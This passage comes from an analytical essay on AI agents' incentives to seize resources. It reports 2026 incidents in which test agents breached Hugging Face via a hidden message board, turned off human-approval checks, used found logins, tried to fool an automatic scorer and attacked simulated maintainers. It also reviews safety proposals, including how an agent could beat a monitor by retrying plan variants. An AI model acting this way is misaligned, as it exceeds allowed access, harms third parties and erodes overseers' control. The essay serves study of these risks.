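The Hugging Face breach shows how much agents' treatment of third parties can depend on opportunity. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. These agents weren't typical, since they had chosen to use a channel they weren't supposed to have. Even so, their behaviour suggests that many of the other agents stayed out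 of the attack because they never found the board.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks (about one per 1,600), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagged actions included reading private messages with a login the model had found and turning off a requirement for humans to approve each action. Socket concludes that Astra behaved better in these settings but might not respect limits everywhere.

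In a separate AISI test, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Socket reports that the targets were simulated maintainers of publicly used software.

The two results are compatible, because a model can cause little trouble across thousands of tasks and still attack someone when that would help it finish a hard task.

These rates leave out other cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

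### Did the tests cause the behaviour?

People have offered several reasons not to read much into these incidents. The most dismissive is that they were publicity. The legal news service Out-Law mentions commentators who wondered whether the companies were showing off how powerful their tools were. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

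A more serious explanation is that all three organisations had turned off the filters AI companies normally use to block hacking attempts, so that they could measure what the models could do. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising" given that its agents also had open internet access.

OpenAI has some experimental evidence for this explanation. It built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products could reduce these attacks by a factor of more than 100. In the runs OpenAI checked, a separate system that reviews an agent's actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

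These results are good news for people who use the products, but what they show about the agents depends on the type of safeguard. A filter blocks an action whatever the model is inclined to do, so it can protect strangers even if the model has little concern for them. An instruction to stay within bounds works through the model's own choices, so a large effect from instructions would show that the model respects other people's boundaries when reminded to. OpenAI's hundredfold figure combines the effects of the instructions and the surrounding software.

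Unclear instructions may also have contributed. AISI didn't tell its agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet, and Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. OpenAI notes that AISI's instructions did name the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. Unclear instructions explain the Hugging Face breach less well, because those agents knew which method they were supposed to use and wrote that they didn't have permission for the attack.

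Impossible tasks were probably more important. OpenAI's test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. AISI likewise found that a mistake in its instructions led some agents to think they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But it also saw agents go beyond the task when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

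Two agents also behaved this way outside hacking tests, though nobody had told them to attack anything. In May, OpenAI gave one agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and the agent tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. A few days later, the other agent needed a protein database that was missing, so it searched Hugging Face using a login that someone had accidentally made public.

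OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to reproduce the functions of a program it couldn't see. It gained access to the hidden program and submitted a copy, which earned it a reward. Over the training run that OpenAI examined, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often. This fits neither the idea that agents' goals are random nor the idea that they match what designers want. OpenAI wanted agents that didn't give up, and its training rewarded some of them for ignoring boundaries.

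Difficult tasks, missing safeguards and flawed training made these incidents much more likely, so they are limited evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary use. But companies want future agents to take on hard tasks with imperfect supervision, so these conditions may become more common.

### Agents that people can still stop

People could still stop agents like these once they noticed them. AISI shut down its test within an hour of an alert, and Hugging Face locked the remaining intruders out after two days. But people were sometimes slow to notice or react. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In June, for instance, staff followed a security alert to the message board that agents were using at the time, and decided the test could continue. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in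 April, but the company didn't discover it until July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

An agent that people can stop may behave well for reasons that would disappear if it became much stronger. Suppose an agent would gain 10 by robbing a company but lose 1,000 if its developers noticed and retrained it. If it expects a 5% chance that they will notice, its expected loss is 50, so it leaves the company alone. An agent that cares about the company's owners would also leave it alone, so the two agents' records would look identical until the first no longer had to worry about retraining.

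There is little sign that present agents make this calculation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face thought a great deal about deceiving the automatic scorer but very little about hiding from humans. Most runs without incidents today probably happen because the agent was trained well or had no need to cross a boundary. But a future model that better understands its position could behave just as well out of caution, and we couldn't detect this change from a low incident rate.

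Bad behaviour is also uncertain evidence of how more powerful agents would act. An agent that robs a stranger to pass a test shows that the claim about incentives can apply to real machines, even when they express some concern for the people affected, but not that the agent would want the whole planet. These agents had tasks that ended, and Anthropic saw no sign that Claude tried to copy itself elsewhere or to escape its test environment on purpose. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents in the Hugging Face breach would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

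A more ambitious test couldn't answer the question either. Giving an agent a real chance to take over the world would be reckless, so researchers would have to simulate one. A capable agent might notice the simulation, and Mythos 5 has already acted differently after deciding that the people around it weren't real. An agent might also behave well because it suspected that the researchers were watching.

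## Can powerful systems be built another way?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares left designers two options, either to avoid building powerful maximising agents or to give such agents the right goals. They presented neither as a finished solution, and thought it "not yet at all clear" how to design a system that reliably lacks the incentive to gather resources or resist change.

### Tools instead of agents

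One way to avoid a dangerous agent is to build something that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in a 2012 critique of MIRI's work. He thought MIRI had paid too little attention to this option. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driving to him. A much more powerful "tool" could work out which action would best serve a purpose, show the user the answer with its reasons and the alternatives, and do nothing more.

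Following a tool's advice isn't always safe, though. A driver can see that a route ends in a lake, but nobody could check every step of a superhuman tool's plan for rebuilding a country's power grid. If people carry out plans they don't understand, the rule the tool uses to rank them matters almost as much as an agent's goal would.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that people would prefer agents to tools because agents would perform better. Part of his argument is that tools demand time and labour from their users. If an agent takes 1,000 steps an hour and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, approving an hour's work takes nearly three hours. For example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that recommended cooling settings to staff at Google's data centres. In 2018 it let a new version control the cooling directly, within safety limits, partly because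 the recommendations had taken staff too much effort to carry out.

Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which experiment to run or which line of calculation to continue will learn more than one that takes whatever data it receives. This is plausible, but a system can choose what to calculate next without having goals for the world. A chess program, for example, decides which moves to examine without pursuing anything beyond the board. Capable systems may therefore have to make some kinds of choices, but companies' main reason to let them act on the world unsupervised is to save time and labour.

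In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited job. A translation service takes in one text, returns another, and is then finished. It might need superhuman knowledge of the world to translate well, but it has no use for money or power stations afterwards. Drexler used the orthogonality thesis to support his proposal, since it implies that a superintelligence can have a small goal. He thought that nearly every practical task either has natural limits or can be given limits.

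Companies mostly give their agents tasks that end within hours or days. But they built general models for this work instead of a collection of narrow services, and short tasks haven't kept agents from using drastic means. For example, each agent that broke into Hugging Face only had to retrieve one piece of data from a practice program. Drexler's argument is stronger about the scale of harm, since an agent with a few hours' work has little use for a planet's worth of resources.

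### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants to build a powerful system that makes predictions but pursues no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) named it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and support research on safer superintelligence. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop it, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be highly intelligent but has no affordances. LawZero aims for high intelligence with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible.

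One of the design's two main features is how it stores evidence. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company announces that its product is safe, and the system records only that the company said so. The system assigns a probability to the separate claim that the product is safe. Similarly, it treats a letter from someone begging for their life as evidence about the writer, not as a pattern to copy. Bengio and his co-authors worry that today's language models pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating human text.

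The other feature is that training never rewards the system for what happens after people use its predictions. Suppose developers published a system's election forecasts and then rewarded it for being right. Forecasts can sway voters, so the system might learn to make forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict. Scientist AI instead learns from a fixed set of past evidence to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given that evidence and some initial beliefs.

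Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call such training consequence-invariant. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the prediction affects which way it goes. To steer the number towards 5, a predictor would have to push it up from both 4 and −4. But invariance requires mirror-image answers in mirror-image situations, so a predictor that pushes up from 4 has to push down from −4 and can't steer towards 5 from both places. The researchers acknowledge that the rule still permits steering towards 0, because pushing down from 4 and up from −4 are mirror images.

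Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety filter, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. Sort all possible predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. At every stage of training:

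P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound is reassuring only if C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones that are equally accurate.

To explain why R should be small, they imagine the predictor filtering the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe and gradual harm to 100 users, it might have to let through 100 dangerous replies to each, making 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily share a cause.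 A predictor that underestimated the danger of slow manipulation would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and such predictors might be far more common than the calculation suggests.

Another problem is that the safety filter could let many small increases in risk add up. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a threshold amount or more. If 1,000 released answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01, the total rise would be 10, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would also have to limit the total, but they assume such a limit instead of deriving it.

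They also leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries and the safety of agents built around the predictor. So LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The case is also still theoretical, because the 2026 paper leaves experiments on its assumptions to future work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that designs meant to be safe in principle tend to differ greatly from the standard method for training leading models, so their developers can't simply adopt methods that already work. LawZero now has government money to try, announced in September 2026 and reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero (2026) gives the amount as "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars.

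### Putting the agent back

Bengio and his co-authors explained in 2025 how someone could make even a perfect predictor part of an agent. A user would ask the predictor what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The user and predictor together would behave like an agent even though the predictor had no goals, as with Armstrong's oracle and paperclip maker. Bengio and his co-authors hope to prevent this with technical safeguards, security and law.

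They also propose using the predictor to supervise agents that other people build. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the consequences before anyone allowed it. This seems more realistic than expecting companies to give up agents, but the predictor, which has no goals, would be checking plans from a system that does and that might keep trying to get one approved. Suppose the check wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that tried 30,000 variants of a harmful plan, each with the same independent chance of passing, would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

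The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer, so such a search is plausible. A supervisor could limit the number of attempts and alert people to repeated refusals. *AI Safety* recommends adding controls at least partly independent of the predictor, which would help if they didn't share its blind spots.

### How autonomous are AI agents in 2026?

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) oppose building fully autonomous AI, now or later, but accept more limited autonomy. They distinguish three levels of autonomy. A system at the lowest level pursues objectives that people set, one at the middle level can also adapt to changes around it, and one at the highest level develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the highest level and has no responsible human oversight.

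Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face also argued against full autonomy in 2025. They rank AI systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only processes text. Further up, it chooses which software tools to use and when to stop, and at the highest level it writes and runs new code on its own. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported about 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

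The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote and ran their own code for hours, which puts them at or near the top of Mitchell's scale. On Adewumi and colleagues' scale, they were mostly at the middle level because OpenAI chose their tasks, although they set themselves intermediate goals that nobody had asked for. Ordinary products usually have more restrictions than these tests did, and some require a person to approve each action. People still choose what deployed agents work on and can shut them down. Current agents therefore have a lot of freedom in how they do a task but much less in choosing its goal.

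Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument depends on a system's freedom to choose its methods. A paperclip maximiser keeps the objective its designers gave it, and the harm comes from the methods it chooses. A ban on machines that set their own objectives would therefore not cover it, unless the ban also required human oversight. Adewumi and colleagues partly recognise this when they warn that autonomous weapons at the middle level could threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversaw them.

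In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and four colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a different boundary, based on how far ahead an agent plans. They argued that testing can't establish that a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent is safe, because the agent might recognise a harmless test and a realistic one would be dangerous. They recommended that governments ban the building of such agents and control the resources needed to build them. The ban would cover a paperclip maximiser. But regulators can detect a large data centre more easily than they can tell how far ahead a trained system plans, and someone could link many short tasks into a long project. Thompson's warning about short-sighted AI also suggests that limiting an agent to short-term planning helps only before it has power.

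Any such limit would have to withstand strong pressure towards autonomy. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars, and they say military rivalry and wishful thinking among developers add to the profit motive. They think competition selects for more autonomous systems and that only global coordination could end the race. A safe predictor might make an agreement easier to reach by offering some of the benefits without an agent. But it would be a weaker substitute for customers who mainly wanted to save labour, the case Branwen emphasised. LawZero itself is now researching ways to extend its predictor into agents.

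### Limiting how far an agent goes

If companies build agents anyway, they might be able to limit how hard those agents pursue their goals. The oldest proposal is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1956. A satisficer accepts any plan that passes some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Suppose an agent's task is to obtain 100 paperclips, and it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Ordering them from a shop might have a 97% chance, so the agent doesn't need to look further.

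But seizing the world's steel supply might also have a 99.9% chance of success, and so would satisfy the rule too. The rule doesn't rank the shop above this plan, so the agent's choice depends on which one it happens to consider first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a powerful agent to do the job is a reliable way to satisfice. The main objection remains that the rule allows a satisficer to leave people alone but doesn't require it to.

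#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful limit in 2015. Her quantilizer starts from a collection of plans we have some reason to trust, such as those human workers might come up with. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how common each was in the original collection.

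Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans and q is 1%. The quantilizer keeps 100 plans and gives each a chance of 1 in 100, when each had a chance of 1 in 10,000 before. No plan has become more than 100 times as likely. In general, if P(a) is the original chance of plan a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's chance of picking it, and c(a) is the harm it would do:

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

expected harm under Q = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P

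With q at 1%, expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if we drew one of the original plans at random, even if we don't know in advance which plans are harmful. If one plan in the 10,000 would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of picking it, while a maximiser would pick it if it ranked highest.

The bound is useful only if the original plans are rarely catastrophic. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe is far too high for regular use, because 50 independent uses would bring the total to about 40%. Making q larger reduces the danger but also the benefit, since a quantilizer with q at 1% performs about as well as the best 1% of human plans. If only one person in a trillion would think of the plan we need, q has to be so small that the bound gives almost no protection. Applying the rule separately to each step also weakens the bound, because over ten steps with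 q at 1%, a particular sequence could become 100¹⁰ times as likely.

Developers already use something similar when they draw several answers from a language model and keep the one that scores best. With n draws, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was with one. But this limit protects strangers only if the model's usual behaviour is safe. Most of the agents that had spent several hours on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so picking at random from their plans would have offered little protection.

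#### Penalties for side effects

Another approach subtracts points for changing the world in ways the task doesn't require. In the 2015 model, suppose an indifferent agent loses π points for taking anything from the human region, h. With v and u again as what it can get elsewhere with and without h's resources, it leaves h alone if:

π > v − u

A penalty large enough to restrain a weak agent might not restrain a stronger one, because v − u can grow as the agent gets better at using the resources it takes.

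Designers also have to define what counts as a side effect. If they penalise every difference from what would have happened without the agent, the agent might cure a patient and then kill him, because he would have died without its help. In 2020, Turner and two colleagues proposed penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power. In small grid worlds, their agents avoided needless damage and left an off switch working, even when the researchers chose the other goals at random.

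Armstrong found a loophole that an agent could exploit by building a helper that shared its goal and then letting the helper restrict it. The agent's measured abilities would stay the same while the helper's grew. Designers could try to count the helper's abilities too, but they would need a reliable way to tell which machines were working for the agent. Success in a grid world, where researchers can list every object, is weak evidence that they could identify the agent's helpers in an open world.

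#### Agents that don't mind when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley focuses on the off switch. He wants to train agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would prefer ten coins to nine if it stayed on in both cases, but it would have no preference between staying on with ten coins and stopping early with three.

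Suppose an agent can leave its off switch alone or spend one coin on blocking it:

| | Chance of staying on | Coins if it stays on | Coins if it stops early | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 50% | **10** | **3** | 6.5 |
| Blocks the switch | 90% | 9 | 2 | **8.3** |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins blocks its off switch. Thornley's agent instead compares blocking the switch with leaving it alone, separately for each possible length of run. Leaving it alone gets the agent one more coin than blocking would, whether it stays on or stops early, so it doesn't block the switch.

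Thornley's agent has no preference between stopping early with three coins and staying on with ten, and it still has none if the ten coins become nine. Economists would call its preferences incomplete. Ordinary indifference would not be enough, because an agent that was exactly indifferent between the original options would prefer stopping early once the ten coins became nine, and it might then try to get itself switched off.

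In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds to collect coins effectively while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. Training can therefore produce the pattern in small systems, but a large language model might learn something different from the same rewards. The argument also assumes that blocking the switch uses some resources, because otherwise the agent would have no reason not to block it. Thornley thinks this assumption would nearly always hold.

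The more serious objection is that an agent can do great harm before anyone switches it off. Thornley's proposal removes one reason for conflict with people, but the agent could still want their land. The proposal helps most if people notice the danger in time, which they didn't always do in the incidents of 2026.

### Learning what people value

The other option is to give the agent a goal whose pursuit is good for people. Incomplete lists of values fail easily, so most proposals have the machine learn what people want instead. In work from 2016 and 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues studied a robot that tries to serve a person's preferences but isn't sure what they are. The robot treats the person's behaviour, including any attempt to switch it off, as evidence about those preferences.

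Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 4. If it lets a person who knows the answer decide, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, and the expected value is 7. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even without a separate rule about switches.

Real people make mistakes. Let p be the robot's confidence that the plan is good, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. In units of 10, deferring is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e, which simplifies to p − e, and going ahead is worth 2p − 1. Deferring is at least as good when:

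e ≤ 1 − p

So the robot defers only while it thinks the person is no more likely to be wrong than it is. At 70% confidence, it tolerates a human error rate of up to 30%, but at 99% it tolerates only 1%. That would be fine if its confidence were justified, but a robot that had learned the wrong values in training could be just as confident, and it would then ignore the people trying to correct it. This is the main objection to relying on uncertainty alone, and more data won't solve the problem if the robot misinterprets the data.

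Scientist AI doesn't avoid the problem of values either, because people still have to define harm for its safety filter. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that a powerful optimiser couldn't exploit would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think a rougher definition is enough for their predictor, since its training doesn't push it to look for loopholes. But an agent supervised by the filter might look for them.

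Soares argued in 2015 that combining limits with good goals seemed most prudent. One reason to combine them is that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. An agent that slightly overrated farms might turn all the land into farms if it maximised. A quantilizer with the same error would pick from plans that people might have proposed, few of which would abolish homes and forests. Good values also help by ranking the harmful ones among those plans lower, so that fewer of them reach the top 1%.

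The combination helps less if the two safeguards can fail for the same reason. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But if a single flaw in training, such as rewards for getting past obstacles, can make both fail, the chance that both fail could be as high as 10%.
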